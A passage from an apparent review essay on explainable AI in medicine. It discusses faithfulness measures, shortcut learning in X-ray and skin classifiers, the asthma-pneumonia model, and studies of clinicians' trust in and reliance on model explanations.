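The top explanation predicts every single-input change perfectly but ranks last on the other two measures. The other two swap places depending on whether one keeps or removes the named inputs. Shanklin and colleagues chose the numbers to make the measures disagree, but this also happens in practice. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, describes explanations of text that ranked best on how few words one must delete to reverse the decision and worst on sufficiency.

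Faithfulness is still a meaningful concept, since each number in the table correctly describes the model. Shanklin and colleagues argue that the measures differ because a list of factors doesn't specify how those factors relate to the prediction. "Blood loss and low pressure" could mean that the prediction depended on those two inputs, that they were enough to produce it, or that the attached numbers forecast what happens when each one changes. Jacovi and Goldberg took a related view in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). They criticized the usual definitions of both faithfulness and plausibility and argued that evaluation has to consider what people take an explanation to mean.

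The choice of test should depend on how the clinician will use the explanation. If an anaesthesiologist knows that a low pressure reading came from a kinked line, a removal test shows whether the warning would stand without that reading. An anaesthesiologist who wants to know whether the two or three factors on the screen account for the whole warning needs the keep-only test. The tidal-volume explanation would mislead both clinicians.

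## Whether expert review exposes a faulty model

Clinicians' review is most valuable when an explanation describes the model accurately but looks wrong to a doctor, because the doctor may have found a fault that doesn't show in the model's accuracy figures. Developers and auditors have caught serious faults this way, but clinicians diagnosing one patient at a time have had much less success.

### A model that learned asthma is protective

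The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project to predict which patients with pneumonia would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) recount in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* that neural networks were the most accurate models, with an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The project team still judged the neural networks too risky to use on real patients.

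Another model in the project learned simple rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying from pneumonia. The project's doctors considered asthma a serious danger in pneumonia, but according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought the rule over and said it was probably a true pattern in the data. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the care worked so well that these patients died less often than those without it.

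Suppose 11% of pneumonia patients without asthma die. Among patients with asthma, 20% would die with ordinary care, but intensive care cuts that to 7%. The records contain only the 7%, so a model trained on them correctly learns that patients with asthma die less often than average. A hospital that used the model to decide whom to send home would send patients with asthma home without the intensive care that had protected them.

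Testing the model on more patients from the same hospitals wouldn't reveal the problem with the asthma rule, because those patients received the same care. The rule would probably even improve the AUROC. Whether the rule counts as a fault depends on what the model is for. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Dont Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, says such a model is good for health insurers but needs repair before anyone uses it to decide on treatment.

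The team assumed that the neural networks had learned the same pattern and knew several ways to correct it. They gave up on the networks because they couldn't check them for similar patterns. For example, pregnant women with pneumonia might also have received especially aggressive care, and a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk.

Caruana and colleagues later returned to the problem with a model that is readable as well as accurate. It adds up separate terms:

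$$g(\mathrm{E}[y])=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j)+\sum_{i\neq j} f_{ij}(x_i,x_j)$$

Each $f_j$ is a curve for one input, such as age, each $f_{ij}$ covers a pair of inputs, and $g$ converts the predicted probability to the scale on which the terms add up. The model had 56 terms, few enough for a doctor to look at them all. Its AUROC was 0.858, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, a model made of many decision trees. The model also linked asthma to lower risk, but a developer could fix that by deleting or redrawing the asthma term.

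Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care, but they wanted to investigate before removing either term. An odd-looking factor is a reason to find out how the pattern arose.

The project was also lucky that treatment had reversed the apparent effect of asthma. If intensive care had cut the death rate only to 13%, the model would have learned that asthma raises the risk of death slightly above 11%. Doctors would have accepted that, even though the model would still have badly underestimated the danger of sending these patients home.

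### Shortcuts in chest X-rays

A model takes a shortcut when it relies on something that accompanies a disease in its training data but is medically unrelated to it. For *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained networks in the same way as several published systems for detecting COVID-19. The 408 positive X-rays came from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, while all the negative ones came from one American hospital. The networks could therefore identify the infected patients by any consistent difference between the two collections, however trivial.

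The networks did well on new films from the same collections but lost half their predictive performance on films from the Valencia region of Spain. Heat maps suggested why, since they sometimes highlighted the lungs but often highlighted the edges of the film, arrows added to it, and the markers that identify the patient's left or right side.

The researchers then tested the suspicion by swapping the side markers between an infected patient's film and an uninfected patient's. The model's predicted log-odds of COVID-19 fell by 5.63 for the first film and rose by 13.85 for the second, an increase that multiplies the odds by about a million. When they swapped random patches of the same size instead, at most four of 1,000 had as large an effect.

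In this case, testing at a new hospital had already shown that something was wrong, and the heat maps helped to identify it. But DeGrave and colleagues point out that such a test can miss a shortcut that works at both hospitals. In both of their datasets, for example, infected and uninfected patients were positioned differently on the film. A network could rely on that difference and still appear accurate when tested in Spain. DeGrave's team concludes that developers should use explanations before deploying any clinical model.

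Developers can also look for shortcuts without using explanations. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes programs that check a collection of X-rays for particular shortcuts. The programs found that image sharpness and contrast could distinguish infected from uninfected patients in COVIDx, a popular public collection, but found no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals. A heat map would be a poor way to discover a difference in sharpness, because sharpness isn't confined to one part of an image.

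Other shortcuts, like the asthma rule, reflect what doctors did. *Auditing the Reasoning Processes of Medical-Image AI* (DeGrave, 2024) describes programs for detecting a collapsed lung that relied on chest drains, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. A skin-cancer system with European approval relied partly on the violet ink that surgeons use to mark skin. Researchers discovered this by comparing the system's output before and after applying the ink.

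### An audit of skin-image classifiers

A heat map of a mole usually shows that the model responded to the mole, which dermatologists would already expect. To find out more, DeGrave, Cai and colleagues used counterfactual images to audit five classifiers, including two smartphone apps (*Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration*, 2023). For each classifier, they trained image generators to make two altered versions of a photograph, one that the classifier would label benign and one that it would label malignant. Two dermatologists independently compared the versions without knowing which was which. They said which looked more like a melanoma and described any differences in their own words. Together, they examined thousands of images.

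Much of what they found was reassuring. Darker pigment in the lesion was the most common difference for every classifier, and most of the classifiers treated it as a sign of melanoma, as dermatologists do. In one false alarm, the dermatologists said they would have ordered a biopsy too. But the classifiers also responded to hair, the texture of the surrounding skin and how pink the whole picture was.

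DeGrave and colleagues checked the pinkness finding by shifting the colour of 20,260 images. As the dermatologists' descriptions had implied, making images pinker shifted the predictions of one classifier, DeepDerm, towards benign and those of the app Scanoma towards malignant. A change of lighting or camera could therefore alter a diagnosis.

Because the dermatologists described what they saw in their own words, they could find faults nobody had thought to list. But they could report only what they could see and describe, so they may have missed patterns that mean nothing to a human. They also couldn't always tell what a difference represented. The malignant versions often had darker surrounding skin, which might mean that the classifiers treat either dark skin or poor lighting as a sign of malignancy. Both would be bad, but they would need different fixes.

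Scanoma agreed most closely with the dermatologists about which version looked malignant, although other classifiers were more accurate. A buyer who chose the app whose judgements looked most sensible would have missed more accurate ones.

### The JAMA experiment

Everyone in these examples was looking for faults. In a randomised vignette study published in *JAMA* in 2023, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether clinicians would notice a fault while diagnosing a patient. They recruited 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, they hypothesised that biased models would reduce clinicians' accuracy and that explanations would help them recover part of the loss.

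In the study described by The Hospitalist, each participant read nine vignettes of patients with acute respiratory failure, which included symptoms, examination findings, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For every patient, participants judged whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were each present, and accuracy was the share of these judgements that were correct. The first two vignettes had no AI prediction, the next six had one, and the last had advice from a hypothetical colleague instead. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see the predictions with explanations and 231 to see them alone, so comparing the two groups directly measured the added effect of the explanations.

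Three of the six AI vignettes used a model that the researchers had deliberately biased. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a model that predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia in anyone aged 80 or over. Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023) describes another that attributed heart failure to overweight people. The explanations were heat maps on the X-ray that made the bias visible. The age-biased model's map came from a program trained to predict age, and it highlighted signs of age such as low bone density. The weight-biased model's map highlighted body fat.

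Clinicians' accuracy was 73% without AI. The table shows how far it changed from that baseline, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction alone | Prediction with heat map |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the biased model, the heat maps recovered 2.3 points of the loss (2.2 from the table's rounded figures), a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The maps may still have helped, but even if the estimate is right, about four-fifths of the loss remained. The heat maps also added 1.5 points with the ordinary model. If they had helped clinicians tell good predictions from bad ones, the benefit with the biased model should have been much larger than that.

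The loss came mainly from lower specificity, the share of absent diseases that clinicians correctly ruled out. The biased model led them to diagnose diseases the patients didn't have, and the maps did little to prevent this. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had meant the explanations to be obvious and was surprised by the result. Faults in real models will often be subtler than the ones in this study.

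However, the setting may have made the fault harder to catch. Each participant saw only three biased predictions in an online survey. A clinician who used the same tool for a year might learn to distrust it. The participants were also not radiologists, so highlighted collarbones may have meant little to them. A sentence saying that the model had relied on the patient's age might have worked better. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the hope behind FDA's review criterion that clinicians will overrule a bad recommendation once they can see its basis.

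### Many cases against one patient

A strange heat map pattern that recurs across 30 films is stronger evidence of a faulty model than one seen on a single film, which could be a fluke. Clinicians who reviewed 100 heat maps for *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray model, rated their plausibility at 4.39 out of 5 on average but noticed that nine highlighted visible artefacts. As a rough illustration, at that rate a doctor looking at one map has a 9% chance of seeing such an artefact highlighted, while a developer looking at 50 has about a 99% chance of seeing at least one. All 100 maps came from correct predictions, so the rate among errors could be higher.

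Developers don't always use this advantage. DeGrave notes that groups who built COVID-19 detectors had published only one to three heat maps each. Some faults are very hard to see in any single case. The asthma term was one of 56 in Caruana and colleagues' model, so a list of the top five factors for a patient with asthma might not have included it. A ranking of factors across all patients clearly showed how heavily Prescience relied on the hospital's identity.

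When a heat map highlights a marker, developers can also move the marker to another film and run the model again, or apply the faithfulness tests to check whether the map reflects what the model used. A doctor can't do either, and can't tell whether an odd map comes from a faulty model, a faulty explanation method or a real sign that doctors don't know about.

A doctor who recognises that the model gave a bad reason still has to make the diagnosis. A man of 84 may well have pneumonia even if the model predicted it only because of his age. The doctor has to ignore the prediction and start again from the evidence, which is difficult after seeing a confident answer. A developer who finds the same fault can hold the model back until someone has fixed it.

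### Faults nobody is looking for

The asthma rule stood out because everyone knew it was odd. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested whether explanations help when the person using them does not know what the fault might be. They trained models with known faults on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one case, they pasted a hospital's tag onto the hand X-rays of every child who had not reached puberty, so the model learned to use the tag to judge bone age. The other faults involved a pattern of stripes and a blurred background. They counted a model as faulty only if adding the tag, stripes or blur to an image switched its prediction to the class associated with that feature more than 85% of the time.

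When a film had the tag and the model relied on it, heat maps usually highlighted the tag. But someone who doesn't suspect the tag may look only at films without one, where the maps didn't clearly reveal the problem. The maps also produced false alarms. Adebayo and colleagues scored how closely each map resembled an ideal one that highlights only the tag, with 1 meaning identical. On the hand X-rays, the four methods scored 0.65 to 0.81 for the faulty model, but also 0.46 to 0.61 for a sound model that ignored the tag. A highlighted marker is therefore only grounds for suspicion until someone moves it to test whether the model relies on it, as the COVID-19 researchers did. None of the methods reliably revealed the blur, even to someone looking for it.

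Adebayo and colleagues then asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some of them had received a warning about possible faults. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Faulty model, with warning |
|---|---|---|---|
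| None | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heat map | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Concept scores (TCAV) | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both a warning and concept scores clearly rejected the faulty model. The concept scores come from TCAV, which measures how much a prediction depends on a concept that the user names, such as stripes, so it works best for someone who already knows which concept to test. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that no method was effective without a warning. That is a little harsh, since heat maps and concept scores lowered the median rating from 4 to 3. But a 3 is neutral, and a hospital could easily still install the model. The participants also weren't clinicians judging medical images, so the results may not apply to that setting.

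*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective at detecting unknown faults. It compares explanations from faulty and sound models. A measurable difference between them is encouraging, but a hospital normally has one model and no sound version to compare it with. The skin-image audit is better evidence that people can find unexpected faults, but it required a purpose-built image generator and patient work by two dermatologists.

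### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, argue that explanations can't justify confidence in a prediction for an individual patient. Doctors have to guess what the model found in a highlighted region, and they tend to assume it found what they would have looked for. Ghassemi and colleagues would rather have developers validate models thoroughly, both at the hospital where they built them and elsewhere, and they warn against making explanations a condition of clinical use. Doctors already prescribe drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials have shown the drugs work.

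Others go further and call explanations harmful. Babic and colleagues argued in *Science* that explanations added after the fact give users only "ersatz understanding", according to HealthExec's *Explainable AI's pros 'not what they appear'*. *To explain or not to explain?* cites experimental evidence that explanations can make wrong predictions harder to recognise.

In *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025) accept that many of these concerns are valid. But they argue that explanations still help guard against losing control of AI systems, which even the most rigorous validation can't prevent on its own.

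The asthma model partly supports both sides. It would have passed validation on past records, both at the original hospitals and at any others that treated asthma the same way. A randomised trial of sending patients home could in principle have exposed the flaw, but only by sending home people who needed intensive care. Even then, the trial might have missed it. Suppose each arm had 1,000 patients, 50 of them with asthma. At the death rates used above, the model would cause six or seven extra deaths among roughly 110, well within the range of chance. Reading the model first would have been cheaper and safer than running the trial.

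Expert review exposes a faulty model only if somebody can read the model and the fault looks wrong to them. For a complex model with an attribution, Ghassemi and colleagues have the stronger case, and the *JAMA* study, published two years later, supports them. The comparison with drugs is less convincing. A drug's chemistry is the same in every hospital, while a shortcut may depend on local scanners, markers and habits, so a good validation result at one hospital is weaker evidence that the model will work at the next.

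Despite this criticism, explanations could still help developers and auditors, who can examine many cases and test each suspicion with an experiment. One use is checking whether a model treats patients unequally. Wang and colleagues suggest using heat maps to see whether models that predict a difficult airway attend to different features in different demographic groups, which they say published studies haven't routinely done. *AI alignment in medical imaging* describes a more direct test, which uses generated images to check whether changing a sensitive attribute would change the diagnosis.

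At the bedside, an explanation may still help clinicians catch errors in the patient's data. If it shows that a warning was based largely on a blood loss of 5,000 ml, an anaesthesiologist who knows the loss was 500 ml can discard the prediction immediately, without understanding how the model works. No developer could have caught that mistake. The *JAMA* study didn't test this use, because the faults it examined were all in the model.

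## What clinicians say about explanations and how far they rely on them

Clinicians treating one patient rarely catch a model's faults from its explanations, but they usually tell researchers they want explanations. Much of the research consists of asking clinicians which display they prefer, how useful they find it, and how much they trust the system. Fewer studies measure how far clinicians change their answers towards the model's, and these measurements often don't match the ratings.

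### Which explanations clinicians prefer

Xian, Mehandjiev and colleagues (2026) tested three ways of displaying the same SHAP values, in a study that the trade journal HealthManagement summarised in *Explainable AI Visualisations for ICU Intubation Risk*. The study's model uses ten measurements tracked over the previous six hours to predict whether an intensive care patient will need a breathing tube within the next hour. The displays were a force plot, which shows whether each input raises or lowers the predicted risk, a bar chart, and a heat map that combined the patient's readings with their SHAP values. The researchers recruited 206 clinicians through Prolific, an online survey panel, to rate the displays for usefulness and ease of use and answer seven multiple-choice questions that tested whether they understood them.

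| Display | Clinicians who preferred it | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Heat map | about 55% | 76% |
| Force plot | 30% | 92% |
| Bar chart | 15% | 90% |

Clinicians preferred the heat map, the display they understood least. It contains more information than the other two and they had only a short time with it, so their poorer understanding is less of a problem than it seems. The average score over all seven questions was 78%, so most of the questions were probably about the heat map, and the scores for the other two displays may be based on only a question or two each. The preference may also have little to do with SHAP. The heat map showed the patient's readings, which clinicians had to look up elsewhere when using the other displays, and an intensive-care doctor would want to see six hours of oxygen settings with or without a model.

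The same difficulty arises whenever clinicians compare explanations that differ in content as well as form. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, asked 32 clinicians, most of them nurses, to rate and rank four kinds of explanation for predictions of death in intensive care. Two highlighted parts of the patient record text that the model had read, one using LIME and the other using the model's attention weights. The third retrieved similar patients, and the fourth was a rationale written by a language model. A nurse who ranks the rationale first may prefer prose, or may like a medical fact that the language model added.

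*Which explanations do clinicians prefer?* (Bergomi, Nicora and colleagues, 2025) compared SHAP with Araucana, which explains a prediction with a small decision tree. The study also included a Bayesian network, a model that people can read directly. The task was to decide whether patients with COVID-19 needed to stay in hospital. Ten clinicians took part and preferred SHAP in 58% of cases, according to *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of 51 studies.

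More worryingly, clinicians accepted the predictions 86% of the time. In a University of Pavia thesis on the same comparison, Orlowska reports that the model classified only half of the cases correctly. Even if the clinicians accepted every correct prediction, they must also have accepted at least about 72% of the wrong ones. Ud Din and colleagues treat this as a sign of uncritical acceptance, and it may well be, though some clinicians might have made the same mistakes without the model.

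Clinicians can also be wrong about how well they understand an explanation. Ud Din and colleagues describe a study in which 27 ophthalmologists looked at six kinds of output and often overestimated how well they understood them. Researchers would not detect this with a survey in which clinicians report only whether an explanation is clear.

### What they say in interviews

In interviews, clinicians often like an explanation because it agrees with what they already think. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency* (2026), cardiovascular professionals strongly supported SHAP, but they judged whether its explanations were plausible, not whether they accurately reflected how the model made its predictions. One was pleased to see a blood marker of heart strain at the top of the list: "That matches what I would have guessed at first glance." Another said, "I don't know what a SHAP value is", although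 most found the chart intuitive after a short explanation.

Röber and colleagues' interviews with 11 Dutch clinicians suggested that a list of attribution scores can look too simple for some clinicians to believe, although researchers often praise attributions for their simplicity. The clinicians were also uneasy about taking responsibility for a decision made with AI, even if they trusted the AI, so a doctor who trusts a model may still not act on its prediction.

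Researchers interviewed 14 experts in Australian critical care for *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (2026). The experts valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar situations. But those are also the situations in which a clinician is least able to notice that an explanation is wrong. The experts' trust also depended on factors such as the system's accuracy and how well it fitted into their work.

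*Explainable AI in hospital clinical decision support systems* (2026), a scoping review, cites two studies in which participants were interested in the model's output but not in how it worked. "I don't really need to know how the algorithm works," one resident physician said. Participants in several of the review's studies worried that clinicians would rely too much on the system, and one expected novices to follow its recommendations automatically. The anaesthesiologists who tested the recovery-room model asked for evidence about how its developers had built and tested it.

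### Trust in two cancer studies

The strongest evidence that explanations can raise trust comes from dermatology. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues (2024) built a system that looks for features dermatologists already use, such as grey patterns or black dots at the edge of a mole. It diagnoses melanoma if it finds at least two of these features. The explanation names the features, outlines them on the image and indicates whether the evidence for each is strong.

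The 116 clinicians who finished the study each diagnosed a set of 15 images in three rounds, at least two weeks apart. They worked alone in the first round, saw the AI's diagnosis in the second, and saw the diagnosis with its explanation in the third. In every round they rated their confidence in their own diagnosis from 1 to 10, and in the second and third they also rated their trust in the AI's decision.

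Chanda and colleagues report that explanations increased trust by 17.5% and confidence by 12.3%, compared with the diagnosis alone. Both increases were highly significant, but the percentages overstate their size. According to the paper's average ratings, trust rose from about 6.7 to 6.95 out of 10 and confidence from about 7.5 to 7.8, or roughly 3.5% each. The researchers probably calculated a percentage change for every image and then averaged the percentages, which would explain the discrepancy. With that method, a rating that rises from 2 to 4 counts as +100% and one that falls from 4 to 2 counts as −50%, so the two average +25% even though the mean rating hasn't changed.

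Trust averaged 7.55 when clinicians agreed with the system and 4.80 when they didn't, a gap more than ten times as large as the rise that came with explanations. When the clinician and the system both diagnosed melanoma, trust was somewhat higher if the system's reasons overlapped with those the clinician had given in the first round (a correlation of 0.23). There was no such effect for harmless moles, perhaps because the system often explained them with a feature that many of the clinicians rejected.

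The explanations always came last, so part of the small rise may be due to practice or to seeing the same images for the third time. More troublingly, when the display in the third round showed that the system had found no strong evidence, clinicians trusted those predictions just as much as the others (6.96 against 6.95).

The clinicians' accuracy was 66.2% on their own, 72.3% with the AI's diagnosis, and 73.2% with both the diagnosis and the explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant, but a later eye-tracking study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (2025), found a significant gain of 2.8 percentage points.

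Rezaeian, Asan and Bayrak (2024), in *The Impact of AI Explanations on Clinicians' Trust and Diagnostic Accuracy*, found that adding explanations did not significantly increase trust. In their study, 28 clinicians, including 17 radiologists, classified breast images as healthy, benign or malignant. They classified ten images without AI, then ten in each of four rounds, with the AI system providing more information each round. The table gives the estimates from the paper's statistical model.

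| What the system showed | Trust (five-point scale) | Clinicians' accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 3.03 | 73.6% |
| Diagnosis and probabilities | 2.98 | 74.1% |
| The same, plus the tumour's location | 3.09 | 66.3% |
| The same, with location at two levels of confidence | 2.89 | 66.8% |

Clinicians trusted the system more in all four AI rounds than they had said they trusted AI before the experiment, by 0.75 to 0.94 points. But most of that rise came in the first AI round, when the system gave only its diagnosis, and trust did not differ significantly from that level in any later round. Accuracy fell significantly in the last two rounds. In the final round, clinicians also took longer and found the system harder to understand than in the first AI round. Rezaeian and colleagues conclude that the harm from explanations may outweigh the benefit.

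That's a reasonable warning, but the evidence for it is weak. Each round had ten images, so a drop of seven percentage points is less than one image per clinician. Everyone saw the rounds in the same order, so fatigue could have caused the drop. If the rounds used different images, a slightly harder set could also have caused it. It's also debatable whether the extra information was an explanation. One network outlined the tumour and another classified the image, so the outline doesn't necessarily show what the diagnosis was based on.

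Trust and agreement were strongly correlated in this study too (0.85). Asking clinicians how much they trust a particular prediction seems nearly the same as asking whether they agree with it.

### Measuring reliance

Agreement is not the same as reliance. A sonographer who would have said 120 days anyway agrees with a model that predicts 120, but hasn't relied on it. To measure reliance, researchers need the clinician's estimate both before and after seeing the model's. The usual measure is the weight of advice:

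$$\text{weight of advice}=\frac{\text{final estimate}-\text{first estimate}}{\text{model's estimate}-\text{first estimate}}$$

Suppose a sonographer first estimates the age of a fetus at 100 days, sees that the model predicts 120, and changes the estimate to 113. The sonographer has moved 13 of the 20 days toward the model's prediction, so the weight of advice is 0.65. A weight of 0 means the clinician kept their first estimate, a weight of 1 means they adopted the model's, and a negative weight means they moved away from it.

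The measure becomes erratic when the first estimate is already close to the model's. A sonographer who starts at 118 days and ends at 123 has overshot the model's 120 by three days but scores 2.5. In their ultrasound study of this task, *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence*, Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) therefore left out cases in which the first estimate was within about a week of the model's.

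Weight of advice also doesn't show whether the clinician was right to change their estimate. Earlier definitions of appropriate reliance were based on whether the model was correct. That works for a diagnosis but not for an estimate of age, which is always off by some amount. Nicolson and colleagues instead compare the model's error with the error in the clinician's first estimate.

| | Clinician moves closer to the model | Clinician doesn't move closer |
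|---|---|---|
| Model had the smaller error | Appropriate reliance | Under-reliance |
| Model didn't have the smaller error | Over-reliance | Appropriate reliance |

If the fetus in the example was really 118 days old, the sonographer's first estimate was off by 18 days and the model's by only two, so moving toward the model's estimate was appropriate and staying at 100 days would have been under-reliance. If the fetus was really 102 days old, the first estimate was off by two days and the model's by 18, so the same move was over-reliance.

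This definition is sensible but has some odd consequences. If the true age was 108 days, the first estimate was off by eight days and the model's by 12, so the move to 113 counts as over-reliance, even though it reduced the error to five days. The definition also treats a one-day move the same as a 20-day move. Someone who blindly copied the model would score well if the model was usually more accurate, so a high score doesn't prove that a clinician can tell good predictions from bad ones.

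### The ultrasound study

Nicolson and colleagues recruited nine sonographers and one obstetric registrar in the UK. Sonographers normally estimate the age of a fetus by measuring it, for example around the head, and comparing the result with a growth chart. In the study, participants had to estimate it by eye from an image of the head, which sonographers are not trained to do. Although well qualified, they were not experts at this task and probably had more reason than usual to defer to a model.

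The model compares parts of the new image with parts of images from its training data and estimates the fetus's age as a range about two weeks wide. Its explanation shows the closest matches, so the sonographer can see, for example, which part of the skull resembles part of a fetus of known age. On average, four matches covered 80% of the model's reasoning. Because the model calculates its estimate from these similarities, the explanation reflects the calculation more directly than most heat maps do.

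Each participant judged 65 images in three stages, at least a day apart: first alone, then with the model's prediction, and finally with the prediction and the explanation.

| Average over ten participants | Alone | Prediction | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 23.5 days | 15.7 days | 14.3 days |
| Confidence in own estimate (1–5) | 3.18 | 3.33 | 3.39 |
| Estimates inside the model's range | 35% | 70% | 73% |
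| Weight of advice | – | 0.65 | 0.71 |
| Appropriate reliance | – | 65.8% | 69.2% |
| Agreement with "I trust the algorithm" (1–5) | – | 3.3 | 3.0 |

The model's prediction reduced the participants' average error by 7.8 days, though they would have done better by copying the model, whose error was 9.4 days. Adding the explanation reduced their error by another 1.4 days, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.6).

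The study had only ten participants, too few to have much chance of detecting a moderate effect, so this result doesn't show that the explanation did nothing. Nicolson and colleagues list how much each person's error changed between the last two stages, from an improvement of 7.1 days to a worsening of 4.6. Based on these ten figures, the 95% confidence interval for the average change runs from an improvement of about 4.5 days to a worsening of about 1.7. That range includes both some harm and a benefit more than half as large as that of the prediction itself. If people generally vary as much as these ten did, a study would need about 80 participants to have an 80% chance of detecting an average improvement of 1.4 days.

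The finding of "no significant effect on reliance" calls for the same caution, because it doesn't show whether reliance rose, fell or stayed the same. The average weight of advice rose by 0.06, but if we treat the two stages as separate groups, as in the paper's test, the data are compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.16 to a rise of about 0.28.

Self-reported trust, if anything, fell, as agreement with "I distrust the algorithm" rose from 2.5 to 3.1, a change that was close to significant (p = 0.084). Confidence rose significantly, but only by 0.06 points on a five-point scale, and the test apparently counted every image separately although only ten people gave the ratings. The participants were also seeing the images for the third time, which could itself have raised their confidence.

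Participants varied widely around the average. Six did better with explanations and four did worse. One participant's estimates fell inside the model's range 49% of the time without explanations and 98% with them, and their error fell by 7.1 days. This participant said that seeing where the model was looking had improved their trust and understanding. Another, who said the explanations "made me lose interest in what the algorithm thought", agreed with the model 97% of the time without them and 69% with them, and their error rose by 4.4 days.

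In both cases, the participant's error could have changed simply because they followed an accurate model more or less often, without learning anything about fetal skulls from the explanation. If the model had been less accurate than the participants, the first person's new trust would have increased their error, and the second person's loss of interest would have protected them from the model's mistakes.

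Nicolson and colleagues make this variability their main finding, and it is plausible. However, some people would have done worse in the third stage even if the explanations had no effect, because people's estimates vary from one attempt to the next. Repeating the second stage without explanations would have shown how much of the variability came from this.

The participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74). The researchers take this as a sign that people knew when explanations were helping, and contrast it with an earlier study in which doctors' ratings of how useful explanations were didn't match how much the explanations influenced their prescribing. But ten people are too few to settle the matter, and the 95% interval for the correlation runs from roughly 0.2 to 0.93. Nothing the researchers recorded beforehand, including age and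 experience, predicted who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used this information to decide whom to show the explanations.

One participant, who agreed with the model on every image in both stages, didn't find the explanations particularly useful. The participant said that if the algorithm had been proven accurate, that was "as much explanation as I need".

### Why more trust is not a success in itself

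Reviews published in 2025 and 2026 mostly agree that explanations can increase clinicians' trust, but differ on how reliably they do so. In the most favourable count, by Ud Din and colleagues, 24 of the 33 imaging studies that explicitly measured trust or confidence reported an increase, seven had mixed results, one found no effect and one found a decrease. *Exploring trust factors in AI-healthcare integration* (2025), a rapid review, also found ten studies that discussed a link between explanations and trust. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* (2025) cites an earlier systematic review by Rosenbacke and colleagues with more mixed results. That review found that clear and clinically relevant explanations could increase trust, while confusing or poorly matched ones could have no effect or reduce it.

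The 24 out of 33 probably overstates the case. In 20 of the 51 studies in Ud Din and colleagues' review, clinicians rated explanations without a formal comparison against, for example, the same prediction with no explanation. Such a study can show that clinicians trust a system, but not that they trust it because of the explanation. About two-thirds of the 51 studies had ten or fewer clinicians, and the reviewers rated most of them as having a high risk of bias. Counting studies also gives a survey of three enthusiastic specialists the same weight as the melanoma study, which had 116 participants.

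An increase in trust is good only if the system is trustworthy. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (2026), a scoping review of 45 studies, found that explanations increased clinicians' trust but could do so even when the recommendation was wrong.

The melanoma study suggests how this might happen. Explanations raised clinicians' agreement with the system from 77.1% to 79.5% overall, and from 63% to 67.9% when the system was wrong. The system was right about 81% of the time, so agreement with its correct diagnoses must have risen by only about two percentage points, less than half the rise for its mistakes. That difference could easily be chance, because the interval for the wrong diagnoses runs from a fall of 1.2 points to a rise of 10.9. But there is no sign that the explanations made clinicians better at telling correct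 diagnoses from wrong ones. Chanda and colleagues nevertheless present the increase in trust as an advantage, arguing that clinicians are more likely to follow advice from a system they trust.

An explanation that worked as intended might lower average trust. Suppose a system is right for 80 of 100 patients, and clinicians rate their trust in every prediction at 7 out of 10. A good explanation could leave trust at 7 for the 80 correct predictions and cut it to 2 for the 20 wrong ones. The average would fall to 6, and the explanation would look like a failure in a survey that reported only the average.

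Clinicians may also trust a system because its recommendations rarely differ from their own judgment. In one study cited by the rapid review, doctors felt comfortable with a psychiatric decision-support system partly because, as one put it, they were "never surprised" by its recommendations. A system whose recommendations never surprise doctors can save them time or reassure them, but it can't correct many of their mistakes.

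Researchers could avoid most of these problems by reporting trust and reliance separately for correct and incorrect predictions, but few do. Ud Din and colleagues found only six studies that explicitly tested whether explanations make clinicians less likely to accept wrong predictions. They classed two as positive, two as negative, one as mixed and one as showing no effect. One of the negative results, the breast cancer study, is a doubtful example. Its clinicians agreed with the system slightly less in the final round than in the first AI round, so over-reliance is unlikely to explain their lower accuracy in the final round. Both positive studies used explanations designed to make clinicians stop and compare. One presented evidence for and against the diagnosis, and the other showed similar past cases.

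## Whether attributions and heat maps improve clinical decisions

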